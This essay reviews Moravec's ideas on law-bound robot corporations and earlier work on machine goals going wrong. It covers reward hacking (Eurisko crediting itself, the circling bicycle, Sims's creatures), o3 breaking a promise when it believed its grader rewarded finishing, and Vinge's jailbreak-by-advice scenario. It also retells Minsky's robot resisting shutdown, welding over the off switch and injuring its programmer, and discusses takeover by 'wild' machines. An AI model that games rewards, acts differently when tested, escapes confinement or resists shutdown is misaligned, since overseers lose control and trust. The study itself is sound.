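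There is a good argument for building law into machines, and it is stronger for companies without employees. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that ordinary companies are already law-abiding by design to some extent. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law. Directors must not deliberately cause a company to act illegally, and they must watch for violations by others. These duties fall on people, who can refuse an order or go to prison. A robot corporation has no directors, so its software would have to do their job.

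O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the gap with the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the law that allows the claim covers only "persons", the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine were deceived.

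The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues is in some ways more modest than Moravec's. He suggested building in perhaps the whole of corporate law, whereas they give priority to central parts of constitutional law, criminal law and the law on civil wrongs, and are open to letting an agent take some legal risks. They also want much of the checking done earlier. In high-stakes settings such as government, anyone who wished to use an agent would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law, instead of relying on a period of tuning to correct it. As a counterpart to Moravec's police clauses, they suggest technical barriers to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure.

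The biggest technical change since the 1990s is that machines can read the law. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a few rules into code, which is also how Weld and Etzioni worked. Today's models can reason about statutes in ordinary language and look up changes, so there is no need for a simple module that contains all of corporate law. Moravec left open the question of who interprets the rules. The answer now is an uncomfortable one, because the system that makes the plans also interprets the law.

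Understanding the law doesn't give a machine a motive to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI agents may not follow the law by default. An honest user may want a law-abiding agent and not get one, because present training methods can't guarantee that an advanced system will do what its user intends. If those methods did work perfectly, a dishonest user could have an agent that breaks the law on command. Moravec's design deals with the dishonest user by putting the law above the owner's wishes, but it assumes that engineers can give a machine the motives they choose.

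The law may also need to change. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Large numbers of agents might learn to get around the rules against manipulating financial markets, for example. A human-run paint company is unlikely to set up seven thousand subsidiaries to avoid a pollution limit, so legislators have had little reason to forbid it. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply them to a machine. Moravec expected "future editions of existing laws", which leaves room for such changes, but someone would have to write them before the companies found the gaps.

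Research on law-following AI is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and is not meant to present a consensus.

### Constitutions for robots

Robotics researchers have meanwhile returned to Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), by Sermanet and colleagues, starts from his story "Runaround". It introduces a set of safety tests called ASIMOV and a method for producing a robot's constitution, a written list of rules for its behaviour. An AI model looks at many undesirable situations, writes rules to counter them and summarizes the results, because the researchers thought that people should not have to invent abstract laws by hand.

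The researchers then have the model amend the rules. One method uses counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a situation. For example, a robot might have a rule against handing anyone a knife. If a cook asks for a knife to chop onions, the rule would wrongly forbid it, and the model can rewrite the rule to depend on the danger to people. Amendments tend to make constitutions more general, and they can improve the scores of both generated and human-written constitutions on the ASIMOV tests.

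This is a fast, automated form of Moravec's tuning, with the advantage that the robot can make its mistakes in a test instead of in a river. It also starts from concrete harms, so it may catch dangers that a legislator writing in general terms would overlook. But an amendment can only correct a failure that appears in some test. If no situation in the collection involves a company dividing its factory, nothing will prompt the model to write a rule against doing so.

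A good constitution also has to govern what a machine does when it would benefit from breaking the rules. Højmark and colleagues tested how o3 behaves in that situation. The late version of the model usually kept its promise to a supervisor when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, but usually broke the same promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

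## What did Moravec expect to go wrong?

Moravec planned for police clauses and a period of tuning, so he expected trouble, some of it from the robots' goals. In the first paragraph of the 1991 article, he wrote that "the unexpected side effects of robot slaves" would probably dominate the story, as they do in fables. He thought the most significant side effect was that robots would make more and more decisions by themselves and slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

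He didn't explain what those purposes would be, or how they would develop from pleasure and pain signals. Over the next decade he described more specific dangers. Some would arise only if something broke, while others would leave people worse off even if every machine worked as designed.

### Companies that are "just doing their job"

Moravec's rogue corporations get their "unpleasant goals" through accident, unintended interactions or human malice. For example, a damaged memory might turn a supplier into a thief, two harmless modules might cause harm together, or a criminal might reprogram a company. The company then has motives that nobody planned for it, and the honest companies can treat it as an exception.

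In 1993 Moravec predicted that, even without any malfunction, companies competing for human customers would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and use them to manipulate people. The superintelligences, "just doing their job", would steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

Suppose a customer buys one dessert a week from a company. The company's model predicts that she will buy four a week if its delivery robot passes her window at about four in the afternoon, when she is tired, so the company changes the robot's route. She enjoys every dessert, no law forbids robots to use her street, and the company earns four times as much from her. The company's calculation leaves out whether she would want to eat four desserts a week if she knew about the route.

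Moravec saw this value mismatch clearly but offered no remedy. His shorter 1994 version leaves out the toddlers but repeats the passage about rogues almost word for word.

He may not have thought of the skill as dangerous, because he admired it in household robots. In the early 1990s he told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that a sense of love would be natural in a robot that serves a person. The robot would estimate what made its owner happy and adjust its behaviour to make the owner happier. He told Platt that a fourth-generation robot would explain "why something that you want to do isn't what you should do", because it loved you. A loving robot and a dessert company can use the same model of the same person with different motives.

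Moravec came close to proposing a safeguard in a panel discussion, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He said that a third-generation robot should know how people feel, so that it would avoid causing "negative conditioning" in them. It should also obey if someone says "just don't do that". This is broader than pleasing the owner, because the robot's simulator models everyone nearby. It could stop a robot from vacuuming at 3 a.m. above a sleeping neighbour. But it wouldn't stop the dessert company, because the customer is pleased every time and has nothing to complain about.

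### A mind that edits its own boredom

Moravec's built-in laws would apply to companies, and he worried about people who gained a company's powers without its laws. In 1993 he expected that people would be able to replace their bodies and brains with machinery and then keep expanding. Without restrictions, he wrote, such people might "routinely trample the planet", on purpose or by accident. If governments banned the conversion, some people would do it secretly, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" when others found out.

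The 1991 article describes one of these conversions. A robot surgeon scans a patient's brain one layer at a time and replaces each layer with a simulation, until the whole mind runs on a computer. The new mind has a speed control, which the patient turns up from 1 to 10,000. At that speed, a friend's five-second sentence seems to last almost 14 hours.

The patient soon gets bored. Moravec described boredom as an alarm that keeps a mind from wasting time, but pointed out that an alarm that goes off too early limits attention span, and therefore intelligence. So the patient edits the program to delay the alarm. Longer trains of thought then require more memory, and further changes follow. Moravec concluded "That's life" after describing how the patient's friends complain that the patient has become more like the machines.

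biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children*, a page of excerpts and readers' notes, quotes Moravec's 1988 design for a conditioning module that would act as boredom in a robot. Without it, a robot that finds a door closed would say "knock knock" over and over until somebody opens it. The module would detect the repetition and issue a weak pain signal each time, so that the robot eventually gives up and does something else. One reader objects in a note that a robot sent to wake somebody should keep knocking, just as an alarm clock keeps ringing.

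In terms of the 1988 design, the patient of 1991 is turning down a pain signal. This can be sensible. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 50 points to the patient, and boredom subtracts 1 point an hour. The patient will give up after 50 hours. If the patient reduces the boredom penalty to a hundredth of a point an hour, the limit rises to 5,000 hours, which may be long enough to solve the problem. With no boredom at all, the patient could work on an insoluble problem forever, and would have trouble noticing the mistake because wasted time would no longer feel bad.

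Moravec did not ask what a household robot would do with the same ability. A robot that loses points for every collision can drive more carefully, or it can switch off the module that detects collisions, which is quicker and always prevents the loss of points.

Moravec's solution was to exile converted people from Earth. People on Earth could improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal status as a human, including police protection, a pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive complete freedom in space and enough money for a comfortable home there.

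Moravec added in passing that voters might let people hedge by sending a bolder version of themselves into space and leaving a copy at home, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". This would change what a person wants so that the person is content with the law, just as engineers would build his robots to enjoy serving.

### How a company becomes an Ex

Moravec called these exiles Exes, a word he also used for former companies. He expected companies to go into space for ordinary business reasons. Large, dangerous plants on Earth would attract high taxes, while customers would keep demanding new products that required enormous experiments. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would build a research division from local materials and transmit its designs to Earth.

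The division shares its parent company's concerns as long as the parent survives. But companies fail, and a bankrupt parent would leave the division unsupervised, with its own energy, raw materials and superhuman intelligence. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

The division still has its built-in laws, but Moravec gave two reasons why they would lose their effect. First, they would rarely apply. A limit on solvent in rivers has no effect on an asteroid, and a duty to pay taxes means little where nobody collects them. Second, the division would keep redesigning itself, with no voters to decide which parts it must keep. A designer who needs memory would have an obvious reason to remove a module that has done nothing for fifty years.

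This story does not require a broken law or a malfunctioning part. It is the best evidence that Moravec understood how a machine's values could drift from what people intended.

It is also hard to reconcile with his claims about companies on Earth. He wrote that their built-in laws would leave them with no desire to cheat. Such a company should object to any redesign that might give it that desire, just as an honest person would refuse a pill that causes dishonesty. Moravec didn't explain why the division would let its laws fade. If the laws last only while voters maintain them, the company has not really adopted them as its own values.

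### Constitutions that evolve

Moravec did expect some values to last. An Ex that could change anything about itself might lose its identity, so he suggested that it would divide its mind into a detailed design, which it would change often, and a constitution, a set of general principles that it would rarely change and deliberately leave unquestioned. He thought that former companies would probably keep much of corporate law and that former humans would probably remain decent, since he saw no reason for them to choose to become psychopaths.

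He also argued that Exes would have practical reasons to behave decently. People can maintain personal relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions. A cheat would therefore soon run out of partners, while a trustworthy Ex would find it much easier to trade and form joint ventures.

But an Ex would occasionally change its constitution, by accident, after long study, or by copying part of another Ex's. Changes that helped Exes survive would spread, and Exes with bad constitutions would die out. Moravec wrote that constitutions would therefore evolve "by Darwinian processes" and become the DNA and the moral code of life after biology.

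Natural selection favours whatever helps an Ex survive and grow, which may not include protecting people. Suppose Exes that control half of all resources have a clause in their constitutions requiring them to leave Earth alone, and that obeying it makes them fall 1% further behind the others each year. Even if they all keep obeying the clause, their share falls to 27% after 100 years and to less than 1% after 500.

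Reputation could prevent this if Exes refused to deal with anyone who harmed people. But reputation protects those who have something to offer, and Moravec did not expect slow humans to have much. An Ex that couldn't keep up with its neighbours would probably get "eaten", and its matter and useful thoughts would then serve another's goals. He thought this might be the usual fate of people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving. He also predicted parasites, many of which would start out as parts of larger beings, so even a superintelligent machine might fail to keep its own components working towards its goals.

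### Tame and wild intelligences

Moravec suggested in 1993 that the police clauses on Earth might expand into a planetary defence against the Exes, but he did not expect people to be safe forever. In his 1999 book, he wrote that the "genteel earthling lifestyle" couldn't last, because sooner or later something from the world of the Exes would "come back to bite". Fehlinger (2001) posted this and other passages from the book in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, after a mailing list member doubted that Moravec's Exes would be so predatory.

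Moravec told Platt in 1995 that the machines in space would compete mainly by being clever. They would turn all the matter around them into computing equipment, and the region they occupied would spread towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. But he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so advanced that people would not understand what had happened to them.

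Moravec expected the machines to later take an interest in their ancestors, as people do in the origins of life, and to have so much computing power that they could recreate human civilization in a simulation using little of it. In an excerpt from his next book, which Blair printed with the interview, the early Exes are simulated too. The machines' growing territory overtakes even those fleeing in starships. These Exes lose the complete freedom for which they had given up their rights on Earth, and live on as simulations, "oblivious to their new status".

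In a December 2000 article, Moravec called the two kinds of machine "tame" and "wild". He wrote that people could create tame superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humanity "for a while", but that the future would belong to the wild ones, which would be beyond human constraints. He had already drawn this distinction, in nearly the same words, in his synopsis of the 1999 book.

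The labels "tame" and "wild" depend on whether people can still constrain a machine, and they indicate little about its goals. The dessert company is tame because it obeys the law and pays its taxes, but it still manipulates its customers. An Ex that has kept its decency may be harmless even though it is wild. A company can go from tame to wild with the same goals if its parent goes bankrupt.

### Six kinds of failure

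The table compares six kinds of failure that concern AI researchers today with the closest passages in Moravec's articles, talks and interviews from 1991 to 2000. "Absent" refers only to these shorter works, since his books cover the same ground at greater length.

| Failure | Mark | Closest passage | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected side effects | Foreseen | The side effects of robot slaves will probably "dominate the resulting story" | 1991 |
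| Loopholes | Foreseen | Companies may find "creative interpretations of the laws" | 1993 |
| Changing values | Foreseen | Built-in laws "diminish in significance" as orphaned divisions alter themselves | 1993 |
| Tampering with the reward signal | Half foreseen | An uploaded mind edits itself "to retard the onset of boredom" | 1991 |
| Goals that carry over wrongly to new situations | Half foreseen | Former companies "rarely encounter situations that invoke their inbuilt laws" | 1993 |
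| Good behaviour only while tested | Absent | "Prototypes uncover only short-term problems" | 1993 |

It is easiest to argue that Moravec foresaw side effects, because he also warned that conditioning modules would interact in ways too complex to predict. He foresaw loopholes too, but only in laws. He expected some conditioning suites to make robots behave in unexpected and even dangerous ways, but he did not describe a robot that exploits a loophole in its suite to earn rewards without doing the job, such as one that rinses the dishes instead of washing them because its modules reward speed.

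Moravec partly anticipated tampering. He described a human mind adjusting its own pain signal, but presented this as self-improvement. He didn't consider that a robot might silence a module meant to protect people, or interfere with the sensor that the module relied on.

Goals can fail in a new setting in two ways. A rule may stop applying, as the river law does on an asteroid, and Moravec recognized this. A goal may also still apply but do harm. In an example from Platt's account of the interview, a company's drive to compete and be efficient is useful on Earth, where taxes and regulations limit it, but in space the same drive leads machines to plunder everything within reach. Moravec attributed this to the lack of supervision. He did not conclude that the goal had always been incomplete and that supervision had made up for what it left out.

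The remark about prototypes concerns problems that take longer to appear than a test lasts. For instance, a robot whose grip weakens in its third year will pass a two-year trial without changing its behaviour because of the trial. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted. Moravec doesn't describe a machine that recognizes a test and adjusts its behaviour to pass, although his third-generation robots would have had much of the ability to do this, since they could model the people testing them.

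### Did Moravec accept the danger or miss it?

Much of this evidence suggests that Moravec saw a value mismatch coming and accepted it. He wrote in 2000 that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, and that this alarmed him less than it alarmed many others because he considered the robots humanity's children. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out" when they could no longer contribute. When Platt mentioned humanity's demise, Moravec replied, "I don't consider it a demise."

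However, his acceptance relied on a prediction that humanity's successors would keep most of its values, which would leave little mismatch to accept. In 1991 he described intelligent machines as "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", and he told Platt that the robots' goals would be "imitations of ours", at least while people still controlled them.

Moravec's account of the Exes gives reasons to doubt this prediction. The simulated afterlife depends on the Exes staying interested in history, but once their constitutions evolve, that interest has to compete with every other use of their resources. The comparison with children is also weak, because children inherit a human brain and so share much with their parents before anyone teaches them anything, while a robot inherits only what its engineers manage to put into it.

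Moravec told Platt that life beyond humanity would contain "far more interesting stories", which assumes that somebody will still care about stories. He accepted that machines would replace people, but he did not say whether he would welcome successors who cared about nothing that people value.

The opposite view is that Moravec saw only malfunctions and missed the general problem. His three causes of rogue corporations support this view, and when Platt asked him about loopholes, he talked about malfunctions. In the panel discussion, he compared society's defences to an immune system. A new danger, such as an engineered disease, may do considerable damage, but then perhaps a thousand times as many people work on stopping it as worked on creating it. This hope is reasonable for diseases and bombs, which people recognize as attacks, but less so for a company whose customers are happy or for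 machines that think much faster than the people trying to stop them.

Moravec foresaw problems with goals as well as malfunctions. The manipulative companies he describes are doing their jobs, and the laws of the orphaned divisions fade while everything is working.

A narrower criticism holds up better, which is that Moravec did not ask whether a working machine under human law might pursue something slightly different from what people meant, and do more harm as it became better at planning. He gave two sentences to an example of this, the companies that steer their customers like toddlers. He treated bad goals on Earth mostly as faults that people could repair, and changing goals in space as a natural part of evolution.

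## What was known by 1999 about goals going wrong?

Almost forty years before Moravec's book came out, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had given the general warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that a fast machine might do something irrevocable before anyone had the information to stop it. He argued that people should therefore check before starting such a machine that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

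Wiener had in mind real programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program scored each possible move by giving numerical weights to things like captured pieces and mobility. Between games it reviewed its record and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Moravec's second-generation robots would also learn by changing weights, and Wiener had already pointed out that the programmer of such a machine no longer fully controls it.

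Checkers has agreed rules for winning, but nuclear war doesn't. A machine that learned to fight one would have to train on war games, because nobody would survive enough real wars to train it. Wiener wrote that if the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory is broken, so the example doesn't fit Moravec's view that companies go rogue through accident or malice.

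Wiener compared the problem of controlling intelligent machines to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. Moravec's answer was to build machines that enjoy serving. Such machines wouldn't resent serving, but they could enjoy serving a mistaken idea of what their owners want.

### What *Cybernetics* says

Moravec cited Wiener's best-known book, *Cybernetics*. The first edition came out in 1948, and Wiener added a chapter on learning machines in 1961. In the later edition, he answers people who had told him "again and again" that learning machines pose no new danger because anyone can turn them off. He replies that people would have to know that the danger point had come to turn a machine off in time, and that having built the machine doesn't guarantee that they will know this.

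The chapter also retells "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the source of the broomsticks that Moravec's robot resembles. Wiener argued that magic in such tales is "literal-minded", and that learning machines are too. Moravec used the same phrase in 1991, but for his first-generation robots, which can't learn. Wiener thought the problem would remain once machines could learn. He added that the values used in training games must match those people hold in a real war. The same condition would apply to Moravec's factory simulations.

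Wiener expected bad results wherever two very different agencies work together and one has told the other only part of their common purpose. His examples came from folk tales and imagined factories. He told people to think hard about what they wanted but offered no way to check a purpose before giving it to a machine, so a roboticist could agree with all of this without changing a robot's design.

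The warning was easy to find but easily forgotten. A much later LessWrong forum post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, describes its author's surprise at how closely Wiener's article matched the forum's discussions of AI risk.

### Rats, Eurisko and virtual creatures

The best evidence in 1960 that a reward signal could drive behavior that didn't serve the signal's purpose was an experiment on rats. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that sent a brief current through the electrode. When the electrode was in certain places, especially the septal area in the forebrain, the rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and they almost stopped when the experimenters switched off the current. Electrodes elsewhere had no such effect,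 or made the rats avoid the lever. In later experiments, some hungry rats pressed for current when they could have pressed for food.

Pleasure normally leads a rat to things that keep it alive, but a lever that scientists installed gave rats the pleasure without those things. A robot that could reach its own conditioning modules could similarly trigger its own pleasure signals, without a scientist's help.

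The experiment became famous outside psychology, and science fiction writers such as Larry Niven wrote about addicts with wires in their heads. Psychologists valued it for showing where in the brain reward signals might originate, but few people saw it as a lesson for building machines.

Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, did something similar without an electrode. It searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics and circuit design using rules of thumb called heuristics, and it could also invent new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth based on the value of the discoveries it had contributed to. One of the new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why it scored so well, and he eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program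 made a valuable discovery.

Lenat treated this as more than a single bug, since the heuristics had access to all of the program's code and could also have changed any safeguard he wrote. He eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't modify it. Moravec's conditioning modules would need the same protection in any robot able to rewrite its own programs. Lenat described the episode in the AI literature, and he and Moravec had both been at Stanford in the 1970s, so Moravec could have known about it. AI researchers mostly retold it as an anecdote about a surprisingly clever program.

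In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He simulated a population of about 300, scored each creature on a task such as swimming or walking, kept the best fifth, and bred variations of them for 50 to 100 generations. Many of the creatures swam like snakes or hopped convincingly. But when the score was speed over the ground, a tall creature could score well by falling over. Sims therefore let each creature fall and settle before measuring its speed.

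The creatures would also exploit mistakes in the simulated physics, even rounding errors, if these helped them move. Sims found this an amusing though lazy way to debug a simulator. Amigo and colleagues later met the same problem when a box teleported into their humanoid's grasp. Sims's experience should have mattered to Moravec, who planned to train whole generations of robots in simulators. A film of the creatures circulated widely, but people who saw it mostly remembered how lifelike they were.

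Each of these cases had its own explanation and fix. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* collected examples from many fields and suggested that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem". By 1999, most of the examples that would have supported this suggestion at the time were already in print, but in the journals of different fields.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), published in the year Moravec's book went on sale, is the clearest example for a designer of conditioning modules. It describes a simulated bicycle whose rider had to learn to stay upright and reach a particular place at the same time. A beginner who falls over every few seconds will almost never reach a distant goal by luck, so the researchers used shaping, a technique from behavioural psychology in which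 the trainer rewards partial successes. An owner who praises Moravec's robot after each correct step of a recipe is also shaping its behaviour.

At first Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the rider for moving towards the goal and did not punish it for moving away. The rider learned to ride in circles near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected points while the circle took it towards the goal and lost none while it moved away. Randløv and Alstrøm noticed that they had been rewarding this, changed the reward, and taught the rider to reach the goal. They reported the circles briefly, as a mistake in an early experiment.

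Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto gave a general warning in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, also published in 1998. As quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), they advised against using rewards to tell an agent how to do its job, because an agent rewarded for subgoals "might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal". Their example was a chess program that captures pieces and loses the game. (The bicycle story has changed a little in the retelling. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* has the rider circling the goal instead of the starting point.)

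By this advice, Moravec's suite is badly designed, because speed, unbroken plates and charged batteries are all means or side conditions. But Moravec had also seen a problem with following the advice strictly. In the earlier example of a task with 100,000 possible sequences, a robot rewarded only for finishing will hardly ever get a reward. Designers needed a way to give hints without changing the goal.

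### The theorem on added rewards

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, at the University of California, Berkeley, found a way to give a learning program extra rewards for progress without changing which behavior is best. They wanted to prevent failures like those of two earlier programs. One was rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. The other played soccer, and two other researchers had rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, which let it touch the ball as often as possible.

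Their method begins by giving every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. When an action a takes the learner from s to the next situation s′, the designer adds this amount to the original reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, γ is the discount factor. The three researchers proved that if the added rewards have this form, any behaviour that is best with them is also best without them, and vice versa. They also proved that for any other form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the added rewards change the best behaviour.

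Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate it with a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever, eventually earning more than any prize at the goal.

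Giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes the problem. With γ at 1, a move forward still gains an extra 3 points, but a move back now loses an extra 3.

| Added reward | One move forward | One move back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 points for approaching | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

Going forward and back now loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added a hint. The same repair works for the circling rider if the potential is minus the distance to the goal. A full circle brings the bicycle back to where it started, so the points it gains and loses along the way cancel out.

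The proof follows the same idea over a whole journey. Starting from situation s₀, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the first remains, and it depends only on where the learner started, which the learner can't change. All ways of behaving therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

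The hints can still speed up learning, because they arrive early. In one test, a simulated learner crossed a grid from corner to corner, losing 1 point per step, and its moves went in the intended direction about four times in five. The researchers roughly estimated the steps remaining by dividing the remaining distance by 0.8, and set the potential to minus that estimate. On a grid ten squares wide, the corners are 18 moves apart, so the starting estimate is 22.5 steps. Klassen points out that if the potential were exactly right everywhere, learning would become easy, since the learner would hardly need to look beyond its next move.

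Moravec's battery module, which could teach a robot to stay in its dock or waste its charge, is a good candidate for this treatment. Suppose the potential is the percentage of charge. Recharging from 20% to 100% earns 80 points, using that charge loses 80, and sitting in the dock with a full battery earns nothing. The robot still learns early that charging is useful, but it can't accumulate points by repeatedly draining and recharging its battery.

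The theorem cannot fix a poor original reward, because it preserves whatever goal that reward expresses. If the robot is rewarded for speed and unbroken plates, its best behaviour is to only rinse the dishes, and hints of the approved form will help it discover rinsing sooner. The three researchers had completely solved a real problem, how to keep hints from distorting a goal that somebody has already stated correctly.

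Reinforcement learning researchers could easily find this work, since the bicycle study and the theorem both appeared at their main machine learning conference. Some roboticists were doing related work, such as Maja Matarić, who in 1994 used rewards for partial progress to teach real robots to forage. The theorem came out some months too late for Moravec's book, but in time for his articles of 2000. From then on, researchers treated distorted shaping as a general problem. It still occurs when designers ignore the formula or reward a game's score. In a 2021 contest described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), many programs playing the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's real objective.

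### Vinge on confinement

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued against using rules or physical confinement to control machines more intelligent than humans, which he expected within thirty years. He was replying to Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, who thought these methods would let people use such machines safely.

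Vinge asked readers to imagine living under house arrest with jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the jailers, so if the prisoner spends seven years working out "helpful advice" that happens to open the door, less than four minutes pass for them. The jailers can't refuse all advice, because they built the prisoner to provide it. Vinge was applying Wiener's point about speed to a machine with its own reasons to escape.

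Vinge argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so people competing with each other would favour the dangerous kind. Moravec's system of corporate law partly addresses this, since law-abiding companies would act together against an outlaw. But the police clauses work only if the outlaw is weaker than the rest combined, and Vinge argued that lawlessness would make it stronger. He also doubted that any government could prevent the machines from being built, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

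Vinge did not ask how a machine might misunderstand its rules. He came closest in a parenthesis, when he wrote that an ideal slave a thousand times more capable than its owner could satisfy "your every safe wish (whatever that means)".

Moravec very probably knew Vinge's paper. Vinge used Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain, and presented the paper at a NASA symposium whose proceedings also contain work by Moravec. The *Whole Earth Review* published a revised version for general readers the same year. Vinge thought controlling superhuman machines was a general problem that people would probably fail to solve.

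### Ninety-nine sheets of paper

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote a much more detailed account of instructions going wrong. He meant it for *The Turing Option*, his novel with the science fiction author Harry Harrison, but Harrison and their editor cut it because it slowed the story down. Minsky (1992) came to agree and later shared the two deleted chapters electronically.

In the first of them, a programmer called Brian asks his robot, Robin, to fetch a few sheets of paper. Brian explains that "a few" means three or four, and then that "three or four" means any number close to those. Robin reasons that four is close to five, five is close to six, and so on, stopping just before 100, which it has seen described as "many". It announces that it will bring 99 sheets. Brian then forbids it to do the same thing over and over, so Robin sets off across the room in increasingly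 elaborate contortions to avoid taking the same kind of step twice.

Later the robot, Robin, sits motionless over a game of chess because the program that sets its priorities has given itself top priority. Brian limits every such program to 1% of the robot's time, but the program makes 99 copies of itself, each with 1%. Another part of the robot detects that the chess has stopped and adds a new goal, to let nothing interfere with the game. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin pushes him away and cuts his arm. It does this because it can't play chess while switched off, not because it wants to survive for its own sake.

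Brian adds a censor to block harmful actions, which is roughly equivalent to a built-in law. It stops Robin from wiring the off switch to a high-voltage line. Robin then welds a metal plate over the switch, so that the censor no longer detects any danger, and wires it up. When Brian makes the censor smarter, it starts to guard against negligence too. Robin blunts the tools, cuts up the electrical cables and welds everything in the laboratory into one lump that nobody can lift. Finally, Robin erases its own memory because it can't prove that its files will never cause anyone pain. Brian concludes, "Simple commandments just don't work, once machines become as smart as this."

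These failures are invented, and a novelist can make anything fail, but each follows from a specific gap in an instruction, and Minsky understood programs better than most novelists. Robin explains that its good manners are only "low-level subgoals", because problems are easier to solve when people cooperate. A reader who knows this has little reason to be reassured by its considerate behaviour.

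The chapters also directly criticize pleasure and pain as a basis for goals. A child who wants to fill a cup tries a fork, fails, tries a spoon, and succeeds. The child learns from the pleasure to use a spoon, but not whether filling the cup was worth doing. In Minsky's theory, children learn that from pride and shame, which only people they are attached to can produce. A robot can likewise learn from Moravec's modules how to reach a goal, but not that the goal itself was wrong.

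In the story, Brian gives up on rules and copies his own instincts into the robot, and he and his colleagues plan to add his conscience. An engineer without a brain to copy could not use this method. Minsky was as well known as anyone in AI, but few people knew these chapters, which presented the failures as comedy. A roboticist was more likely to come across Clarke's study of Asimov's laws or Weld and Etzioni's harm-avoiding planner, both in print by 1994.

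### The Extropians discuss Moravec

Moravec also had critics who read his work closely. In July 1993 he discussed a draft of "The Age of Robots" on the mailing list of the Extropians, the transhumanist group whose conference later printed it. A digest of the list's messages (Extropians Digest, 1993) includes his reply to Robin Hanson, who was planning to study economics and thought Moravec's economics was sloppier than his physics.

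Hanson asked whether people would be unable to find useful work, whether ownership of robots would spread the gains, and whether prosperity would end war. His sharpest criticism was that Moravec had combined a peaceful, socialist Earth with a ruthless scramble in space because he couldn't choose between two visions. Moravec largely conceded this. In the easiest future, he wrote, "the robots simply take over as soon as they can". His own scenario would delay this a little, on one planet, through "some deft social-robotic engineering".

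That phrase covers the conditioning modules, the built-in laws and the police clauses. In these messages, Hanson did not ask how any of them worked. His objections, which were about wages, investment and politics, were good, but a company could meet them all and still divide its paint factory into seven.

A neighbouring thread, "Enslaved AIs", came closer. Steve Witham called copying some AIs and culling others "a very powerful and monstrous technique" for controlling them, but doubted that it would work quickly enough. He expected AIs to dominate the economy soon after the first one reached human level, and said that once somebody put a copy on a public server, "it's all over". Perry Metzger replied that if there was any way to do it, people would find it. They disagreed about speed, and neither raised the possibility that culling might favour AIs that only seemed obedient.

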